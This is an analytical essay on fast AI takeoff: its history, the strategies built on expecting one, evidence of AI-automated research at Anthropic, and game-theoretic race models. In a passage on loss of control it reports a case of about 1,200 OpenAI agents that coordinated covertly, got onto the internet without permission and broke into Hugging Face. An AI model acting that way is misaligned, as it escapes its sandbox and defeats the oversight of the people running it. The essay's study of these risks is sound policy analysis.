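# Hazards of AI strategies that assume a fast takeoff

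## What a fast takeoff is and which plans rest on expecting one

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, which is too short for legislatures, regulators or treaty negotiators to respond during it. People disagree about how likely one is. Those who expect one have drawn conclusions about what researchers should publish, where they should work, how many AI projects there should be, and what the first developer to succeed should do with its success. A fast-takeoff plan is a strategy whose main steps make sense only if a fast takeoff is likely.

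### Speed, jumps and leads

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses two common definitions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would be far more capable, perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs. A takeoff is the transition from AGI to superintelligence. If AGI came in January 2030 and superintelligence in 2050, the takeoff would be slow, and governments would have twenty years to debate it. If superintelligence came in April 2030 instead, the takeoff would be fast, and most parliaments would have barely begun to consider it.

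A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. A discontinuous takeoff contains a jump above the earlier trend, such as a new training method that overnight yields the gains forecasters had expected from the next ten years. If systems' abilities instead doubled in a year, then in six months, then in one month, the last stretch would be very fast, but anyone who had plotted the earlier doublings could have seen it coming. The difference matters to planners because only the smooth curve gives them some warning.

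Most people who expect a fast takeoff expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, so that progress speeds further progress. Suppose one generation of AI needs six months to build the next, and each new generation does the same job in half the time. The intervals are 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and their sum never passes twelve months. If each generation instead saves only a tenth of the time, the sum approaches 6/(1 − 0.9), or sixty months. And if the problems get harder exactly as fast as the AI systems get better at solving them, every generation takes six months and progress does not accelerate. In reality, shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would cut any such series short. Showing that recursive self-improvement is coming is therefore not enough to show that a fast takeoff is coming, because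 the speed depends on how much time each generation saves.

The last basic term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. One example that Rendall and colleagues take from the literature is a state whose AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the rival with no nuclear deterrent. They add that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this would work, because he thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. The faster the takeoff, the more a given lead matters. A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival is ahead by only a fortieth of a ten-year takeoff, but it would finish a three-month takeoff by the time the rival started.

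### From Good's machine to the automated laboratory

The idea of a fast takeoff dates back to at least 1965, when I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called it the last invention humanity need ever make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

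Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the speculation into a claim about strategy. Most later disputes about takeoff repeat parts of his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that a single project's AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected the gains to spread across many firms, as they had in earlier economic revolutions.

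Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the subject most of its vocabulary, including the term "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom defined the rate of improvement as the effort and skill applied to making the system smarter, divided by the difficulty of making it smarter. If the system itself supplies most of the effort, that effort grows with the system's intelligence, and if the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty also falls, growth is faster than exponential. Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" only if it took minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it took months or years. Many later writers count months as fast too, because a legislature cannot do much in days or in months.

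The picture of how a fast takeoff would happen has changed since 2014. Good and Yudkowsky thought mainly of one machine rewriting itself. The current picture is of a company whose AI agents do a growing share of its research. Rendall and colleagues describe feedback loops that could run through better algorithms, better chips and more capacity to make them. This picture is less strange than the earlier one, and parts of it can now be measured.

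### Four conclusions people have drawn from speed

Secrecy is the oldest of these plans. If the final stage of development takes only months, anyone who learns the method could finish before others could intervene, so those who know it should keep it secret. In 2018, MIRI stopped publishing most of its new research by default, partly because it feared speeding up the development of dangerous systems.

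Others have argued for one central project, usually a national one. They reason that if a few months' lead decides who has power afterwards, and close rivals will skimp on safety to keep up, then a single well-guarded project should have the lead and enough computing power to hold it. According to Rendall and colleagues, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024 that the US government set up "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

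An insider strategy tries to make AI safer through positions in, or private influence on, leading developers and governments. Its proponents reason that if laws take years and the takeoff takes months, only people who already have such positions or influence when it begins will affect how it goes, so people who care about safety should get them beforehand. The strategy appeals to individuals more than to governments because a person can act on it by applying for a job.

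Another plan is for one actor to take a drastic step called a pivotal act. The term comes from Yudkowsky's circle and means a single action that decisively changes the world's course, such as a developer using its AI to stop all rival projects. Proponents argue that if the next developer is only weeks behind and less careful, the first to finish has no time to persuade anyone and must stop the others itself.

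These arguments make sense if takeoff is fast, because ordinary alternatives such as publishing, legislating and negotiating then look too slow. Without that premise, the arguments lose their urgency. In ten years, a rival can catch up, a regulator can learn the subject and a treaty can go through several drafts, so it becomes hard to say why one group should decide in private for everyone else.

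### The state of the evidence in late 2026

The most detailed public account by a developer is *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026 for Anthropic, a frontier developer that makes the Claude models. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that they were producing four times as much as they would unaided, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

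The research results matter more than the line counts, because a takeoff needs AI that can do research. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. In another experiment, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. However, the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

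Anthropic says Claude is still poor at choosing which problem to work on. It tested whether a model would have picked a better next step at 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged that Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. At least as important, at 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

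Favaro and Clark sketch three futures. In the first, which they think unlikely, the trend stalls for lack of research judgement, chips or power, and the world spends years absorbing the AI it already has. In the second, which they believe is where things are heading, AI does most of the development work while people set directions and check results. They apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did 80% of the work ten times faster and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster, and no further improvement in that 80% could make it more than five times faster. Anthropic has already met a version of this, with human code review as the new bottleneck. The third future is full recursive self-improvement, in which the supply of computing power and the discovery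 of more efficient algorithms set the pace and people are left mostly with oversight. Only this one comes close to the classic fast takeoff. No AI system can yet design and develop its own successor without people, and Anthropic writes that this outcome is not inevitable.

Critics doubted both Anthropic's evidence and its motive. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful but is no "great leap", and that he did not believe the company's accompanying call for an option to slow down was genuine. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all boarding a "hype train". Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days earlier, which gives the critics' suspicions some support. A motive to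 exaggerate doesn't make the figures false, but it is a reason to have someone else check them.

Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would require about ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thought this far too high and guessed that making staff work about five times faster would be enough. By that estimate, a true fourfold gain would already put the company close to a doubling, so either staff overestimated their gains or the company underestimated how close it was.

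According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by August, up from none in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction, still under human supervision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then spent eleven weeks examining the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October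 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully retrace the reasoning.

A doubled pace, meaning two years' progress in one, is much slower than a fast takeoff. If the pace stayed there, institutions would have less time but could still respond. The worry is that it may increase further. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

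### A belief with power behind it

The expectation of a fast takeoff is no longer confined to a small group of writers with no power to act on it, as it was for most of its history. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, states that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He was answering OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that each developer promise not to cross certain limits on model capability until its ability to understand and monitor its systems had caught up. OpenAI had published its own concerns about recursive self-improvement in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, had backed some slowing of development,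 and President Trump had pushed back.

Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This claim is about what the winner gains, and someone could believe it while expecting a takeoff to last thirty years. In practice, this belief and the expectation of a fast takeoff support each other, because a fast takeoff would make finishing first decisive.

A government that believes its rival is six months from a decisive strategic advantage will act on that belief, even if the takeoff would actually take twenty years. It would resort to secrecy, a crash programme and pre-emptive action, and its rival would respond. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to fire nuclear weapons in a crisis, even if no such strike were possible.

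## How to write out and test what a plan assumes

Suppose a minister hears that takeoff will last three months, and that the country therefore needs a secret national project. The minister could believe the forecast and still reject the project, because the forecast is only about speed. The project's advocates would also have to show that finishing first would bring lasting power, that the AI would follow instructions, that the people in charge deserve such power, and that nobody outside the project could help in time.

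### Five premises

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four assumptions that someone must accept to think that a state should race: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage; the state's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some rival is racing or is likely to. A fast takeoff appears only as a supporting argument, not as one of the assumptions, because it would make AGI seem nearer and the advantage more plausible.

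Fast-takeoff plans usually assume that takeoff will be fast, that the first developer's lead will be decisive, that the developer can control its AI, that the people in charge are trustworthy, and that outsiders cannot help in time. Even if takeoff lasts only three months, any of the other four assumptions could be false.

The lead a plan assumes may not hold if two developers start the takeoff a week apart, or if a spy copies the leader's model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI.

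A fast takeoff can itself cause a loss of control, because developers have less time to find the faults in one generation of AI before it builds the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. If a much more capable system permanently escaped its developer's control, the developer would gain nothing from having finished first, because no person would hold the advantage.

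Even if everything technical goes well, trust in a developer can fail, because it could finish first, keep full control of its AI and use it to seize power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon doubts that any accountability mechanism could be secure enough to trust even one's own government with godlike powers. A plan should therefore specify who would hold the power, who could remove them, and why removal would still be possible once they had that power.

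The premise about outsiders often rests on a confusion between acting during a takeoff and preparing for one. A parliament may be unable to pass a law during a three-month takeoff, but it can pass one beforehand that takes effect when certain evidence appears. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in this way.

### A break-even calculation

A planner can use numbers to work out how confident they must be in a plan's premises before acting on them. As an invented example, suppose a step gains 30 units of value if every premise holds and loses 10 if any premise fails. If p is the probability that they all hold, the expected value is 30p − 10(1 − p). This is zero when p = 10/(30 + 10), or 25%, so the step is worth taking only if p is above 25%.

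Now suppose the step needs three premises: a fast takeoff, a decisive lead and controllable AI. The planner gives the fast takeoff a 50% chance, the decisive lead 50% if the takeoff is fast, and control 50% if both of those hold. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The expected value is −5, so the step fails the test. It would break even if each probability were about 63%. With five premises, each would need to be about 76%.

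The "ifs" matter because the truth of one premise can change how likely the others are. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will be controllable in general might put the chance at only 40% in a fast takeoff, and 40% is then the number to use. A decisive lead, by contrast, probably becomes more likely as the takeoff gets faster.

Defenders of these plans fairly object to multiplying the probabilities of a plan's premises. Almost any claim looks unlikely if you split it into many steps, give each a modest probability and multiply, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". A step may also do some good in a way that the list of premises leaves out. For example, a well-guarded data centre is useful even if nobody ever gains a decisive lead. The planner should count such partial successes and leave out premises that the step does not need.

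The stakes matter as much as the probabilities:

| Gain if all premises hold | Cost otherwise | Break-even probability | Expected value at 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 25% | −5 |
| 100 | 10 | 9% | about +4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | about +116 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | −750 |

With a gain of 1,000 and a cost of 10, a planner who gives the premises a 12.5% chance of being true should go ahead. People likewise insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that.

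The same reasoning can justify any step. If the gain is a million, a chance of one in 100,000 is enough, and since nobody can measure what saving the future is worth, anyone can pick a gain large enough to justify the step they favour. Fearon makes a similar complaint about what he calls "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. He argues that if we may credit AI with any power that physics allows, there are infinitely many threats and no protection against them. The only rational course would then be to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. Even racing for these powers would not make sense, because nobody could be trusted with them.

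I think there are two good replies to this problem, and neither requires ignoring large stakes.

One is to count large possible losses as well as large possible gains. A crash programme that might prevent a catastrophe might also cause one by building a dangerous AI, and including that risk raises the bar to 50%, as the last row of the table shows. The other is to compare the drastic step with the next best step instead of with doing nothing. If a safer measure would secure 970 of the 1,000 units with no downside, the drastic step adds only 30, and the bar returns to 25%.

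### How likely is a fast takeoff?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good imagined, mainly because new ideas get harder to find. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, that physical limits eventually constrain growth, and that fast growth often stops. A well-known 1960 model of population growth implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but growth has since slowed.

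Most people who take an intelligence explosion seriously accept that ideas get harder to find, but ask whether a growing workforce of AI researchers would outweigh this. The key number is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. If it is above one, each doubling of efficiency adds more than enough research effort to produce the next, and progress accelerates. If it is below one, progress slows down.

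Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They give roughly a 50% chance that progress would accelerate through better software alone once AI does all the research. The chance rises to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% if AI and robots also build them. The 90% is not the chance of a fast takeoff, because these extra feedback loops are slower. Training a new model takes about three months, producing a new stock of chips takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. In one scenario they consider plausible, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later. Their odds also don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

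A newer estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is almost the same. Tadepalli ran a model of AI research many times with different plausible inputs, and software progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the runs. In this model, AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough and also do more research with the same computing power, and neither can make up for the other. The return on taking over tasks is 3.45, well above the required value of one, but the return on efficiency is only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, software progress never became self-sustaining, while in the fifth with the fastest, it did so 85% of the time. The match between 49% and 50% is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both estimates draw on the same small literature about past efficiency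 gains.

Chan and colleagues, who include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics, cite somewhat higher returns, between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half if these returns held after full automation and nothing else got in the way. But researchers' need for computing power to test their ideas may well get in the way, and Tadepalli's model leaves this bottleneck out. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if those tests have to grow along with the largest models.

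In the earlier example of generations that take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, infinitely many generations fit into a year only because each takes half as long as the last. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) proves that when progress comes in such steps, it cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time per generation shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however much each generation improves. Since training and experiments probably need some minimum time, Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up, settle at a fast but steady growth rate, and finally level off. This offers little reassurance, because even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but that he still finds one credible.

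Ord's paper also weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. How fast progress appears therefore depends on whether we measure it by rating or by odds.

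Given this evidence, neither 5% nor 95% is a sensible probability for the speed premise. The estimates near 50% are for acceleration after full automation, which does not necessarily mean a takeoff lasting only months, and they leave out several obstacles. But a large one-off speed-up could make the takeoff short even if progress never accelerated again. Better data would help, but perhaps not enough. Ord warns that tiny differences decide what happens near the borderline, and Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 is very close to it.

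### Would the lead be decisive?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that being ahead in AI may not be enough to dominate a rival. If AI systems were numbered by capability, a country with a level-30 system might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The rival can also stop the gap from growing by stealing the leader's AI. On a five-level security scale, level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes could not bring them to level four or five. A rival that cannot steal the leader's AI could sabotage or bomb its data centres. They do not consider this argument conclusive, since AI might also make the leader's defences much better.

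Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even an enormous gap between two nuclear powers would not let one conquer the other. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. AI would change this only if it made possible a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's weapons, or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would require finding every weapon at the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. An enemy facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle bombs in. However quickly an AI designs new weapons, factories also have to build them and armies need time to learn to use them.

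This is a strong argument about nuclear states invading one another, but a lead in AI could be decisive in other ways. The argument doesn't cover countries without nuclear weapons, and a country's missiles don't help if a company or faction inside it uses AI to take power. Fearon also admits that he is not sure what could be done about an AI that could brainwash or blackmail leaders, though he finds such powers fanciful.

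How much a lead matters also depends on what drives the takeoff. Davidson and colleagues think that a large intelligence explosion driven by software alone could concentrate power in one country or even one company. If progress also needs better chips, countries such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence. If it needs many more factories, China and the Gulf states probably gain influence too. A planner should estimate the chance of a decisive lead separately for each kind of takeoff.

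### Sorting the steps

Since both disputes are unresolved, it makes sense to go through a plan step by step and ask what each step would do if the takeoff lasted ten years.

Some steps help whether takeoff is slow or fast. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making AI companies report how much of their research is done by AI, and Ord suggests that companies report how long each generation of AI takes. Governments can ask for this information now, without settling the dispute about speed.

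Other steps help only if takeoff is fast, but have little downside if it is slow. Examples are war games, emergency plans and a legal power to pause particular AI research in data centres. If such a step gains 30 units of value in a fast takeoff and loses 1 in a slow one, it breaks even when the probability of a fast takeoff is about 3%. The downside can be larger, though. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed power to pause research to slow down every company except its favourite.

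Finally, some steps do harm if takeoff is slow. A crash programme that skips safety tests, a forced merger of all developers or an attack on a rival's data centre could do damage that lasts for the whole ten years. For these steps, the planner needs the full calculation, which estimates the harm separately for each way the premises could fail and allows for the chance that the step itself makes a fast takeoff more likely. It is usually better to wait for more evidence before taking them, but waiting is risky too, because Ord shows that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm that an explosion is under way without strong assumptions. The planner should therefore decide in advance what evidence would be enough, such as the time between generations falling from six months to two, and who outside the project must agree that it has appeared.

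## How winner-take-all payoffs reduce safety effort

Fast-takeoff plans usually assume that the AI race has a winner-take-all payoff, meaning that almost all of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. If second place is worth almost nothing, even a developer that badly wants to avoid a disaster may cut its precautions, because losing would leave it with no control over what the winner builds.

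### A race in one formula

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the model that most later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, with every value between zero and some maximum equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

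For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.4. It loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5 and then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

A team's enmity, e, measures how much it minds losing to a rival. The team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At an enmity of 0, it does not care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

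Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team leads the second by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − d. Its payoff from winning that way equals its chance of avoiding disaster, which is just under s − d. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses d/e, or 1 if d/e exceeds 1.

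With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is therefore 0.2 at an enmity of 1, 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5, and 1 at an enmity of 0.2. If the leader tried 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 it would get by holding back. The leader's limit is 0.4 because both options are then worth 0.2 to the second team.

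Enmity in this derivation refers to how bad the second team thinks losing would be. Even a leader with no enmity of its own has to cut its precautions if its closest rival thinks losing would be terrible. A plan that openly aims at a decisive strategic advantage gives the rival a reason to think so, and therefore reduces the precautions the planner's own side can take and still win.

### More teams and more information

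Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for teams that know every team's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. The "range" is the largest possible difference in capability. A team that drops all its precautions can make up for all of that difference when the range is 1, but only a quarter of it when the range is 4. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

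| Teams | Enmity | Range | No capabilities known | Only own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

These are consequences of the assumptions and not forecasts. What matters is which way the risk moves.

More teams usually mean more danger, because the top two are likely to be closer together. The average lead is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. But more teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. At a range of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to about 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

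Information about rivals' capabilities can also raise the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a range of 4, it raises the risk from 8% to 23%, because even a very strong leader cuts its precautions if it learns that the second team is close behind. At lower enmity and a smaller range, the same information reduces the risk from 56% to 42%. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also find that states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but have more reason to take risks if they discover they are close.

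Total ignorance is the safest case in every row, since a team that doesn't know where it stands gains little from cutting safety slightly. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this, because teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be. Developers now compare their models on public benchmarks, so staying ignorant is much harder. Armstrong and colleagues favour merging teams and building trust between them, and warn that secrecy can hinder trust.

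### What a belief in a fast takeoff changes

Enmity is the difference in value between winning and a rival's win, divided by the difference in value between winning and a disaster.

Suppose two governments each value their own safe success at 100, the other's at 80 and a disaster at 0. Enmity is 20/100, or 0.2, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead takes full precautions. Now suppose the technology and the lead stay the same, but both governments come to expect a fast takeoff and decide that finishing first is worth 200. Enmity rises to 120/200, or 0.6, and the leader's safety falls to 0.33. If they also decide that losing would leave them at the winner's mercy, and so value the other's success at only 20, enmity rises to 0.9 and safety falls to 0.22.

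*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies the reverse case, in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profit. If the winner gives half of the prize to causes that everyone values as highly as winning, enmity halves. At an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, this raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4.

People who favour a single well-guarded project can use the same formula to support their plan, because safety depends on the lead as well as on enmity, and a team with a large enough lead can take full precautions. A fast takeoff might make a lead of a few months harder to close. If belief in a fast takeoff doubled both the effective lead and enmity, the leader's safety would stay the same. But a plan can raise enmity as soon as a rival hears of it, while a lead takes work to build and a spy can erase it.

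The fraction also shows why fear of disaster should make people careful. If the two governments valued a disaster at −1,800 instead of 0, enmity would fall from 0.9 to 0.09, and the leader could again take full precautions. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives an example from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. He later decided that the project should stop if the chance was above about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

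Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real question was whether the physicists had the right model. A hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated, because they had misjudged one of its ingredients. Still, a limit of three in a million is far below the risk that Rendall and colleagues fear in an AI race, where officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

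However, caring more about survival than about winning may not keep players cautious. In Polborn's own model, players choose how few restrictions to put on a dangerous technology, and fewer restrictions make it stronger. The result depends heavily on how much a small advantage affects who wins. If a small advantage almost entirely determines the winner, all players drop every restriction, even if they value victory very little compared with survival. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. This matters for fast-takeoff plans because they often assume that a lead of weeks will decide the outcome.

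### The same prize in a shorter race

The expected length of the race can affect safety effort even if the prize stays the same. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which teams tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate the best strategy. Development takes a fixed number of steps, each step earns some income, and the first team to finish gets a large prize. Safe teams pay a cost at each step. Unsafe teams move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned, and others may find them out along the way.

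In one set of simulations, the prize is 10,000 and the income from each step is 4. The prize is worth 100 per step in a race of 100 steps, far more than the income, but only 0.01 per step in a race of a million steps, where it hardly matters. When the risk of a setback is 60%, unsafe teams dominate the short race, while safe teams and teams that copy their rival's last move dominate the long one.

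For short races, the results depend on two thresholds for the risk of a setback. Suppose unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast. Two teams that behave alike split the prize, but an unsafe pair finishes sooner and may lose everything. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But a team that is unsafe when its rival is safe takes the whole prize, which makes unsafe behaviour much more attractive to copy. Safety therefore spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would do better if all were safe. Han and colleagues conclude that this is the range where regulating a short race helps.

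When the chance of a setback is below 33%, the model favours unsafe development, and in very long races it sometimes favours more risk-taking too. This conclusion depends on how severe a setback is. A team might reasonably accept a 30% chance of losing its earnings to work 50% faster, but nobody should accept a 30% chance of extinction for the same gain in speed. The results hold when all the racers share the loss, but the measure of welfare counts only the racers' benefits, so it leaves out harm to everyone else.

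Safety also depends on which teams compete with each other. In the first model, any team can compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds much less unsafe behaviour when a few teams have many more connections than the rest, and suggests that regulators could influence the whole field through these few teams. Arranging the teams on a grid, where each competes only with its neighbours, makes almost no difference.

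### Would the disaster happen anyway?

Later models disagree about whether a large enough disaster would deter anyone from deploying an AI first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that it would not. Two players decide whether to deploy first. In an invented example, deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster costs each player 1,000. If the AI is worth V and the winner takes everything, the first to deploy expects 0.8V − 200 − 10, and the other expects −200. Both expect to lose 200 from a disaster, so that loss doesn't affect the choice, and each player wants to go first whenever V is above 12.5.

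Going first has a positive expected value only if V is above 262.5. When V is between 12.5 and 262.5, both players race even though each expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster is 2,000 instead, the region grows, because the upper limit rises to 512.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5.

This result assumes that holding back makes no one safer, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI at the same moment. Suppose instead that holding back reduced the chance of disaster from 20% to 15%. It would then reduce the expected loss by 50 units, and a player would deploy first only if V were above 75. Doubling the loss from a disaster would raise this limit to 137.5, so the size of the loss would matter again. The loss also doesn't cancel in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because a team that cuts its own precautions makes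 a disaster more likely if it wins.

Tan's model becomes more worrying when a player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it believes its rival's AI has only a 70% chance of being safe, it expects to save 100 units by going first. That is more than the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even a worthless AI. Greater fear of a disaster therefore makes it more eager to race. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. That reasoning could be correct for the most careful company, but not for all three.

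*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, which affects the risk of catastrophe. Once the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources makes a catastrophe less likely when the number of firms is below the critical level and more likely when it is above. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in a race with only a few firms.

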